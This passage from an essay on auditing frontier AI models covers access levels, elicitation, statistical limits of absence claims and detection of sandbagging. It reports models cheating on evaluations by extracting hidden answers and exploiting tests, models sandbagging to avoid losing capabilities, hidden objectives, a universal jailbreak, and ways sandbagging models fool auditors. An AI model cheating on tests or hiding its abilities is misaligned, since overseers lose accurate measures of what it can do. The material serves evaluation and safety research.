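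This is weaker evidence for white-box access than it first seems. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which of them it needed. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the other teams' success largely to samples of the training data. A single team can also fail for reasons unrelated to access.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared methods on a much larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in copies of an open Llama model. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

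With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Tools that used the model's internal activity raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on models trained more strongly not to confess. The best tool was black-box and succeeded in 58% of runs. It gave the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format, and used a second model to write many different openings.

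Extra access helps only if the auditor ignores what she doesn't need, which the agent did not always do. One tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the model then often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent wasted effort on false leads. The results may therefore reflect immature tools and an inexpert agent more than the limits of white-box access.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for models trained to keep a secret, such as the user's gender. The most effective method was to write the beginning of the model's reply, so that the model had to complete a sentence about its secret. This and a related method revealed the secret more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings. Reading the model's internal activity helped less. A model that refuses to answer may not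 need to call up the secret, which would leave little for a tool to detect.

Both sets of researchers planted the secrets themselves through brief fine-tuning, and a problem that arises during ordinary training may be harder to find. Black-box methods have also done worse against sandbagging. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, these methods were not enough to identify the sandbagging models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025).

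Still, the most effective black-box methods require writing the start of the model's reply or turning off the chat format, which the public often can't do because ordinary chatbots don't allow it. A developer could let auditors do both without exposing any weights, so this is one of the easiest ways to improve an outside audit.

### Trading access for data and computing power

An auditor who can't get deeper access to a model might be able to compensate with more queries or more computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far this works. They trained probes to carry out three kinds of audit, varying the depth of each probe's access to the model, its number of queries and its number of parameters. They ran each combination 64 times. If two combinations performed equally well, one resource could substitute for another.

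The first audit estimated a fairness gap in 1,650 small classifiers. The gap is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|.

More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, and larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the classifier's outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them to estimate two averages. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, likewise says in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that inputs and outputs may be enough to examine unlawful discrimination.

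In the second audit, the probe had to detect a developer who cheated by sometimes returning the model's response to a different input from the one requested. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers and measured success on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only the yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5, however many queries or parameters it had. On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

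In this experiment, no number of yes-or-no answers could establish that they came from the model in question. This matters for the burden of proof because an auditor often has to trust the developer that the answers it supplies came from that model.

The third audit looked for lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true, and some were told to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model told to deceive gave a wrong answer that it otherwise got right. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

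Here, more transcripts could partly replace access to hidden layers. The probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, so thirty times as much data helped almost as much as access to one layer. They did best with both, scoring 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. For Mistral, more data could make up for the missing layers, but on average across models it could not.

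The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie they scored close to chance. More data often lowered scores on these new kinds of lies, and deeper access did too for some of them, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the kind they were trained on. An auditor who reports a lie detector's accuracy should therefore say which lies she tested it on.

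Goyal and colleagues treat their results as lower bounds, because a better probe might do more with the same resources. This matters most for the negative findings. On average, these probes could not use 3,000 transcripts to replace a hidden layer, but a better probe might. Two of the three audits used tiny classifiers. The third used benchmark transcripts already labeled as honest replies or lies, and an auditor of a new model would not have those labels. The study did not vary access to fine-tuning or training data. Its exchange rates are too specific to copy into a regulation, but a regulator that can't get access to internal activity has good reason to ask for more queries instead.

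### Why developers limit access

Developers worry about theft, trade secrets and users' privacy, and each worry calls for a different remedy. Theft of the weights is probably the most serious, because a thief could run the model without any safeguards. But auditors rarely need a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run their tests on the developer's servers and receive only the results. Auditors could first write and debug the tests on a mock model. The developer would still have to check the results before returning them, because some combinations of weights and internal activity would let an auditor reconstruct the model.

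Trade secrets are harder to protect, because test results can reveal them. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can give away details of a model's size and architecture. Evaluators who work for several developers may also carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own staff may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because competitors regularly try to hire them. Confidentiality agreements, conflict-of-interest rules and secure rooms at the developer's offices reduce the risks of outside evaluation. On-site work has a precedent in the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors.

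Privacy is mainly a reason to restrict access to training data and records of users' conversations, and a much weaker reason to withhold a helpful-only version of the model. A developer can still let an auditor search the training data for particular text, such as passages from a novel, without handing over the rest. NTIA also suggests limiting what researchers collect and obscuring sensitive data before they store it.

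A helpful-only model could also help a malicious evaluator with a cyberattack. To reduce this risk, developers can vet evaluators, log what they do and give them accounts that expire. But the logs also let the developer see which tests the evaluator runs, and the developer can then correct the model's answers to those tests without fixing the underlying fault. Evaluators should therefore withhold some tests until the developer has committed to a final version of the model.

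### The least access each claim needs

In the table, "least" means the lowest level of access that would let a competent tester make a reasonable case. Even the access listed may not be enough to support a claim that something is absent.

| Claim | Least access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a dangerous task | Public interface | One real success is enough, if the safeguards don't prevent it |
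| The model contains a particular text | Public interface | A long word-for-word match is strong evidence, if the system did not look the text up |
| The model's predictions differ between two groups | Public interface, with many queries | The claim concerns only outputs |
| Safeguards, and not ignorance, stop the model from helping | Helpful-only version, with classifiers off | A refusal doesn't reveal what the model knows |
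| A monitor that reads the model's reasoning works as reported | Raw reasoning | The auditor has to repeat the measurement on the same text |
| The developer supplied the model's real responses | Raw scores or internal activity | Yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing in Goyal and colleagues' test |
| Ordinary users can't get dangerous help | Helpful-only version and raw reasoning, plus fine-tuning if users can fine-tune | The tests have to cover everything a user could do |
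| A thief with the weights couldn't get dangerous help | Fine-tuning and weights | A thief could retrain the model |
| The developer removed the dangerous knowledge | Fine-tuning and internal activity | The knowledge may remain even if the model never expresses it |
| The model has no hidden objective | Weights, internal activity and training data | The only team without weights or data failed in Marks and colleagues' game |
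| A particular work was *not* in the training data | Training data and records | A model can fail to reproduce a work that it trained on |

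## Showing that a capability is absent

Even a tester with every kind of access in the table above can report only that the methods she tried did not work. To support a claim that a model lacks an ability, she has to rule out other explanations for its failures. The model may have refused, lacked a tool or run out of tokens partway through, or the task may have been impossible. The procedure below addresses each of these.

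| Step | Who can do it | How a mistake shows |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim and the assumed user | Anyone | No possible result would refute the claim |
| Remove refusals | The developer, or an auditor with a helpful-only version | The transcripts contain refusals |
| Choose the harness | Anyone with API access, though the developer knows the model best | Another harness gets a higher score |
| Set the token budget | Anyone who can pay, within the developer's query limits | Many attempts end because the tokens ran out |
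| Raise the budget until scores level off | The same, but the cost excludes many outside parties | Scores are still rising at the highest budget |
| Try further training | The developer, an auditor with fine-tuning access, or anyone if the weights are public | A few examples produce a large jump |
| Read the transcripts | Whoever ran the tests, though raw reasoning usually needs the developer's consent | Successes turn out to be cheating, or failures turn out to be broken tasks |
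| Report what remains untested | Whoever makes the claim | Another tester could not repeat the work |

### Stating the claim

No test can support the claim that a model "cannot carry out cyberattacks", because the claim doesn't specify the attacker, the target, or the budget. A testable claim would be that a skilled programmer with API access and $10,000 of tokens can't get this version of the model to take over a particular simulated network in more than 1% of attempts.

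The version tested matters because developers often keep training a model after the first tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for an earlier version in AISI's original evaluation.

Developers rarely state what would prove them wrong. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published with new models in spring 2025. These reports were among the most detailed of their time, but none gave concrete conditions that would overturn its conclusions about chemical and biological risk, and none fully described how the developer elicited the model's capabilities.

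The type of claim also determines the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes claims about what a model can do at its best, comparisons between models, and claims about safeguards. A comparison needs the same conditions for every model, while an absence claim needs the strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably assemble, so a good comparison can be a poor test of absence. For example, AISI limits its standard hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and warns that this understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and also solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed.

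Outside parties usually can't remove a model's refusals, but auditors sometimes can. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had a "railfree" version as well as the final one. A tester without such a version can at least count the refusals and exclude those attempts from the results.

### Choosing the harness

The playbook's central rule is that "avoidable under-elicitation is a measurement failure". If the harness or the budget stopped a model from doing something it could otherwise do, the score does not measure that ability. If a developer reported a low score from a poor harness, a regulator that adopted this rule would make the developer repeat the test rather than give the score a little weight.

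The harness can have a large effect on a model's score. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better in simulated network attacks when the harness uses compaction, which condenses earlier work so the model can keep track of a long task. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecast that put Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 33% on a set of software tasks with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. It also cites an evaluation of 33 harnesses in which the models' ranking stayed stable although their scores were hard to predict. A stable ranking helps when comparing models, but a claim that a model lacks a capability depends on its score.

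The problem persists in newer models. In *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, Buntz (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning test, with the standard harness and nearly 100% with a custom adapter.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes choosing a harness by trying the model on a small set of development tasks and fixing failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. METR then runs the main test on separate tasks. The developer has an advantage in choosing a harness because it knows which tools the model trained with. OpenAI now gives outside evaluators guidance on getting the most from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent.

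A tester can also check the harness on a model known to have the ability. If that model fails too, the new model's failure is little evidence that it lacks the ability.

### Raising the budget

Until late 2025, many models got stuck early, and extra tokens mostly added cost. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security firm Irregular, found that newer models could benefit from 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Each doubling of tokens raised the success rate by about the same amount. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

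On AISI's simulated networks, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI concludes that a score from such a test applies only to the harness and budget used, and that reports should call it a lower bound on the model's capability.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, give a numerical test for levelling off. Let y(B) be the score, in percentage points, with a budget of B tokens. The rate of improvement at that budget is

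g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀(2).

One test of whether a score has levelled off uses g, the number of points a tenfold increase in tokens would add if the score kept rising at the same pace. The score counts as level if g is below 1. If a model scores 40% with 50 million tokens and 42% with 100 million, g is about 6.6, so the tester should keep raising the token budget. If it scores only 40.2% with 100 million, g is about 0.7 and she can stop.

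By this measure, the AISI result varies across models and tasks. On the 32-step network attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. The later version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, at a high score. All ten models tested on shorter hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. But on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, so a budget that is more than enough in one field may be far too small in another.

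Scores can also level off because of how the tester allocates tokens. On HealthBench, longer attempts added almost nothing, but dividing the same number of tokens among ten separate attempts raised the pass rate from 50% to 78%. A question counted as passed if any of the ten attempts passed, so the gain matters mainly for users who can recognise a good answer.

If a model never fully succeeds, its score stays at zero and passes the levelling-off test at any budget. The tester therefore needs a measure that can rise before the first full success, such as the number of steps completed in the network attack. A model that reaches step 10 with 10 million tokens and step 16 with 100 million is still improving, even if it has never finished the attack.

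Irregular's proposal for choosing a budget has the same weakness. It uses the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the budget grows, this cost first falls and then rises, and the tester picks the budget where it is lowest. But the cost per success is undefined when there are no successes.

### Trying further training

Once the score has levelled off, the developer can fine-tune the model on examples of the task. If the assumed user could also fine-tune the model, a jump in the score refutes the claim that the capability is absent. If the user could not, a jump suggests that the earlier prompts missed something, and the developer should go back and improve the harness, unless a comparison model that lacks the ability improves just as fast. Fine-tuning is also one way to check whether the model was deliberately underperforming.

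### What 60 failures prove

Suppose the model fails all of 60 independent trials. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is 5% when p is about 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 5%. For n trials without a success, a good approximation is

p ≤ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound shrinks slowly. It takes 3,000 failures in a row to get it down to 0.1%.

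Only genuine attempts count, so if 12 of the 60 trials ended in refusals, 48 remain and the bound rises to about 6%. Repeating the same task is a bigger problem, because the results may not be independent. METR found that among tasks of about the length GPT-5 could complete half the time, the model always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Sixty failures on one task are therefore weak evidence that the model would fail another. METR runs each task six times, so 60 trials would cover only ten tasks. If the model either always or never solves each task, those trials amount to ten observations, and the bound is 26%.

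A 5% success rate may also be enough for an attacker, who can keep trying. AISI puts the average cost of an attempt with 50 million tokens at around $10. Sixty failures would then cost the tester $600 and still leave open a success rate of about 5%, at which an attacker pays about $200 per success. A run of failures can rule out only average costs per success below about a third of what the tester spent. To show that a success costs at least $100,000 on average, she would have to spend about $300,000 on attempts that all fail.

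All of these figures apply only to the set-up used in the trials. The trials put a limit on s(e) for one method e, but ability is the maximum of s(e) over every method in E. For example, a model's failures without a debugger contain no information about how it would do with one, and running more trials without a debugger doesn't change that.

Google's Naptime project, whose harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score so sharply, shows how badly this can mislead. Google tried the harness on Meta's security tests from *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, quote Meta's conclusion that language models "have a ways to go" on these tests and were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. Glazunov and Brand thought the tests were unrealistically hard, because a model received a whole program and had to reply with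 a single input that would exploit it, without writing out any reasoning.

Glazunov and Brand repeated the buffer overflow tests with Meta's prompt, giving four models up to 20 attempts per task, and saw only partial solutions. If a model fails a task 20 times, we can be 95% confident that it fully solves that task less than about 14% of the time, and for that prompt the bound may well have been correct. But when they let the models reason, browse the code, run Python and use a debugger, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.02 to 0.99.

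### Reading the transcripts

Scores alone don't show why a model failed. While reading Naptime's transcripts, Glazunov and Brand noticed that the prompt, which they had kept close to Meta's, contained no instruction to look for a flaw and exploit it. Adding one raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to 0.72. They also found a fault that made some of the more advanced tasks too easy. After they fixed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score on those tasks fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

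How the attempts ended is also informative. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests without feedback, 34% of attempts at command-line tasks used up all their tokens, so a larger budget might have changed the result. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level maths problems, only 6% of attempts did. Nearly all the rest ended because the model kept giving the same answer, which more tokens alone would probably not fix.

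Transcripts matter even more when a model cheats. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag attempts that may involve cheating, and several people then review them. OpenAI notes that this review cut the estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6.

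METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends almost entirely on how it scores the model's attempts to cheat. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

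| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why that interval runs to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure, since METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on METR having found all the cheating. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would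 put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

None of the three scoring methods is quite right for showing that a capability is absent. Cheating on a task doesn't show whether the model could have done it honestly, so counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have. If a developer wanted to show that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't complete projects that take a person two weeks (80 hours), the first row would support the claim, but the second would leave it open. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would be better.

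In a post that OpenAI had to approve, METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. METR relied on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is a reasonable way to judge a model, but a trend can't rule out a sudden jump, and the other results came from OpenAI, which made the model.

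METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. This finding also applies only to the harnesses and budgets METR used. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the same update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities they track are getting harder to measure.

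### Can outsiders do better than the developer?

The evidence only partly supports the view that developers, because they have the most access, are the only ones who can reliably test for the absence of a capability. In Naptime, probably the best-known case of testers improving on an earlier result, Google got much better results from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo than Meta had. Both companies were outsiders to the model, so the case doesn't show an outsider beating a developer. The difference came mostly from Google's knowledge of how human security researchers work.

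GPT-5 is a closer case. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the model was about as good at hacking challenges as its predecessor o3 and could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided. De Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power*, then put GPT-5 into the system their company, XBOW, uses to find weaknesses in clients' networks. The system supplies hacking tools designed for language models, and a coordinator directs a team of specialised agents. The system's pass rate on XBOW's own tests rose from 55% with a mix of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models to 79% with GPT-5. With GPT-5, it also broke into nearly twice as many real targets in the same time.

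XBOW has an interest in the result because it sells this system. It also didn't repeat OpenAI's tests or compare GPT-5 directly with o3, so its results don't refute OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 was below its threshold for high cyber risk. But they make it hard to argue from OpenAI's tests that GPT-5 added little for attackers. OpenAI had warned that its own results were probably lower bounds, since a better harness could raise them substantially.

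Outsiders can also find an advance that a developer missed because its test was too easy. In OpenAI's report on o3, the model scored 59% on a multiple-choice virology test, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later ran a harder version in which the models had to find every correct answer. According to Reed and colleagues, o3 scored 44% on it and o1 scored 35%. The two models may have tied on the easier version because scores on it had reached a ceiling.

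In 2026, OpenAI gave AISI a set of malicious hacking requests to test GPT-5.5's safeguards. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got harmful answers to all of the requests. They used Codex to build a harness that applied the pattern automatically over long conversations. OpenAI concludes that tests of safeguards should use attacks as strong as a real adversary's. AISI was working as an auditor, so the case doesn't show what someone with only public access could have done.

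Most outsiders do worse than these specialists. *Frontier Lag* finds that academic papers typically make claims about a model's abilities without saying how they elicited them. An outsider's failure to get a model to do something is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do it, though a verified success is as good as the developer's own.

A developer can't defend a claim that its model lacks a capability just by pointing to its better access. The developer needs that access to remove refusals and fine-tune the model, but outside specialists may know more about hacking or virology. A developer with a serious claim should give such specialists a helpful-only version of the model and a large budget, and pay them to beat the developer's own score.

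### When a developer may stop testing

A developer that claims a model lacks a capability can stop testing as soon as a genuine success refutes the claim. It needs much more evidence to stop testing and maintain the claim. The model's score should have levelled off on a measure that gives partial credit, in the best harness available, and neither separate attempts nor fine-tuning should have raised it much further. The transcripts should show that the remaining failures came from the model itself. The upper bound on the model's success rate should also be below the rate stated in the claim.

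A better harness could still overturn the result. The developer can reduce this risk by having several teams build their own harnesses. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability and that, if it does, each team has a 60% chance of revealing it. If one team finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability drops to 29%. A second failure lowers it to 14%, and a third to 6%, which is below the regulator's 9% threshold in the earlier example. These figures assume that the teams' failures are independent, so three teams that share a harness would provide little more evidence than one.

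If the developer runs out of time or money before this point, it can stop testing, but it can't claim that the capability is absent. It should report the score as a lower bound on what the model can do. It can then narrow the claim, for instance to users with a smaller budget, or treat the model as having the capability and rely on safeguards.

In either case, others need to know what the testers did. OpenAI recommends that reports describe the claim, the tasks, and the model's settings, tools, harness and safeguards. They should also give the number of tokens and attempts, the cost, and the checks for cheating and other distortions. A report claiming that a capability is absent also needs to list what the testers left out, such as fine-tuning, teams of agents or budgets above 100 million tokens.

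The claim should also have an expiry date, because harnesses improve and tokens get cheaper. If the price of tokens halves, a user with $10,000 can buy twice as many, and the developer has to test the same model again at the larger token budget.

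## Checking whether a model is hiding what it can do

The procedure above assumes that a model does as well as its harness and budget allow. A sandbagging model deliberately does worse, so its score can level off and its failures can look like honest mistakes even though it still has the ability.

Suppose a model fails to report a flaw in a program. If it declined to look, that is a refusal. If it had no way to run the program, the cause may be under-elicitation, which a better harness would fix. If it could have found the flaw but reported that the code was clean, it was sandbagging. Refusals usually show up in the transcript, but when a model sandbags well, its transcript looks like that of a weaker model.

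OpenAI's playbook adds a motive to the definition, counting underperformance as sandbagging when a strong performance would conflict with some objective. Motive matters for deciding whom to blame, but a regulator that only wants to know whether a model is dangerous can ignore it, because the ability is equally dangerous whatever caused the low score.

### Where sandbagging could come from

A model's own reasoning may lead it to sandbag. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception before release, gave GPT-5 situations in which a high score would have a downside for the model. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. The goals that testers wrote into its instructions strongly affected how deceptive it was, so this doesn't show how often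 a model would sandbag without being given such goals. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* also lists evidence of sandbagging in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Training could also cause sandbagging by accident. A developer that tries to remove dangerous knowledge may only suppress it. Training a model to stop refusing might replace open refusals with poor answers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* mentions both possibilities.

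Finally, a developer may want its model to score low, because under many safety policies test results determine which safeguards the model needs. The developer could avoid some of those safeguards by training the model to fail the tests. This case is the most awkward for the burden of proof, since the developer controls the training records that would show what happened.

### Models with a known answer

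To test how well a method detects sandbagging, researchers need models whose true ability they know. They use password-locked models, which perform badly unless the input contains a password. Anyone with the password can check what such a model can really do.

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could underperform on tests of dangerous abilities while doing as well as before on other tests. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) concludes from this that a model or its handlers could shape its scores more or less at will. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to show certain abilities only when given a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. A few good demonstrations of the task were often enough.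 When the testers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, often worked too, though less reliably.

Hofstätter and colleagues followed this up in 2025 with models that were harder to unlock because the lock also changed their internal activity. Fine-tuning still recovered the hidden abilities, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity directly, did not.

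More recent work looks for methods that don't need demonstrations. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares a locked model's normal activity with its activity when the tester writes the start of its reply. Writing the start of the reply is enough to restore part of the hidden ability. The method then looks for the parts of the network where the activity differs. It still requires access to the model's internals.

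### The auditing game

The fullest test of detection so far is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which AISI, the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic published in December 2025. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. The red team had trained two of the five to sandbag by performing like a smaller model unless a password was present.

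The blue team had the weights of all five models and a small model it knew to be honest. In phase one it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and train probes on the models' internal activity, but it could not train the models themselves. In phase two it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune each model on up to 16 worked solutions from a stronger model. A verdict counted as correct if the team put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or at 50% or less for an honest model.

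| Model | What it was | Blue team's suspicion, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly in phase one, Oak, and two in phase two, Cedar and Maple. After phase one, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The researchers suspect that the team exaggerated its confidence because the rules rewarded high figures, but the ranking was also poor.

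Cedar's mistakes did not reveal that it was hiding what it could do. One question asked how many musical instruments were in a list that also contained a couch and four chairs. Cedar correctly answered 11 with the password, but answered 8 without it. The honest small model made a similar mistake and answered 6.

The honest models, meanwhile, often appeared to be hiding ability. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts found its score of 49.9% suspiciously close to 50%. The team mistrusted Yew partly because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better, but Yew was a copy of the honest small model with extra layers that did nothing. The team also tried many different prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, on the theory that only a sandbagging model would improve much. Honest models often improved at least as much as Cedar.

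Probes trained to detect deception did better. They pointed to Cedar on many of the tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team chose not to rely on them. In an easier trial game with five other models, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and made no false accusations. The red team had not given the honest models in that game any odd habits. Real models do have odd habits, although nobody chooses them to confuse an auditor.

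### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

In phase two, the blue team trained the suspect model many times over on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a problem from the test, and kept the version with the highest score. This restored all of Cedar's hidden performance, which is how the team caught it. The team ran out of time before it could try the same on Oak's hacking tasks. The researchers did so after the game, when everyone already knew Oak was sandbagging, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points, back to full performance.

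The method worked less well for detecting sandbagging. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of science questions, and the honest small model gained 10 on a reasoning test. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so they only had to copy the winning moves. Oak's gain was also misleading, since its password raised its score by only 13 points.

These false alarms hardly matter to someone who only wants to know what the model can do, because the higher score counts no matter why the earlier one was low. The tester does have to avoid demonstrations that, like the tic-tac-toe one, give away the answers.

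Training a model on one task may not reveal what it is hiding on another. Training Cedar on a science question improved its hacking score by 17 points, because it sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) broadly. Oak sandbagged only on hacking, and training it on other tasks did not improve its hacking score. Training the two models to stop refusing did not improve their scores.

The researchers warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags in pursuit of a goal, because that model might resist. But their models may also have been unusually hard to catch. The red team trained them directly to sandbag, so they did not have to reason about when to fail, and the blue team had no such reasoning to read. Both sandbagging models came from the same Llama model, and all the tests had clear right answers. With ten models across the two games and one blue team,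 the study is too small to estimate how often any method works.

In a later study, from May 2026, Ryd and colleagues found that training could remove sandbagging only if the model could not tell training from deployment, according to a summary by MATS, a research training programme. If the model can tell, it may do well in training and go back to sandbagging afterwards.

### What a warning is worth

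Suppose a test flags 70% of sandbagging models and 30% of honest ones, and a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a given model is sandbagging. Out of 1,000 such models, the test flags 70 of the 100 that are sandbagging and 270 of the 900 that are honest. The chance that a flagged model is sandbagging is 70 out of 340, or about 21%. If the test doesn't flag the model, the chance is still about 4.5%.

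A second flag from a test with the same error rates would raise the probability of sandbagging from 21% to 38%, but only if the two tests make independent mistakes. A habit like Baobab's could easily trigger both. For a single flag to justify 90% confidence, a test that catches 70% of sandbaggers would have to flag fewer than 1% of honest models.

Whether 21% is enough depends on what the regulator wants to do. Suppose that releasing a sandbagging model would do 50 times as much damage as the corrective training costs, and that the training works. The training is then worth requiring whenever the chance of sandbagging is above 2%. Both 21% and 4.5% are above that, so the regulator should require the training whatever the test finds, and could skip the test. But 21% is far too low to justify accusing the developer of cheating.

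Asking the model is no better. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 questions about sandbagging to two Llama models that nobody had trained to sandbag. The larger one falsely confessed on three questions and the smaller one on six.

A more promising idea comes from psychologists who assess whether people are faking an impairment. On questions with four choices, someone who knows nothing should get about 25% right by guessing. Guessing would produce a score of 15 or lower out of 100 only about 1% of the time, so someone who scores 15 probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. This test would rarely flag an honest model. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small models told to underperform favoured answers in a certain position rather than avoiding the right ones. A model that always picks the third option scores about 25% if the right answers are evenly spread, the same as guessing.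 The test would also miss a model that underperforms but still scores well above chance.

### When the model recognises the test

Because a model's true ability may be unknown, testers often look for a tendency to sandbag. They give the model a reason to score low and see whether it does. *Propensities Please* (2026) tells the model that it has already answered 10 questions correctly, and that models with more than 10 correct answers go through training that removes some of their abilities. A model that then starts failing has shown that it is willing to sandbag, but not that it did so on any other test.

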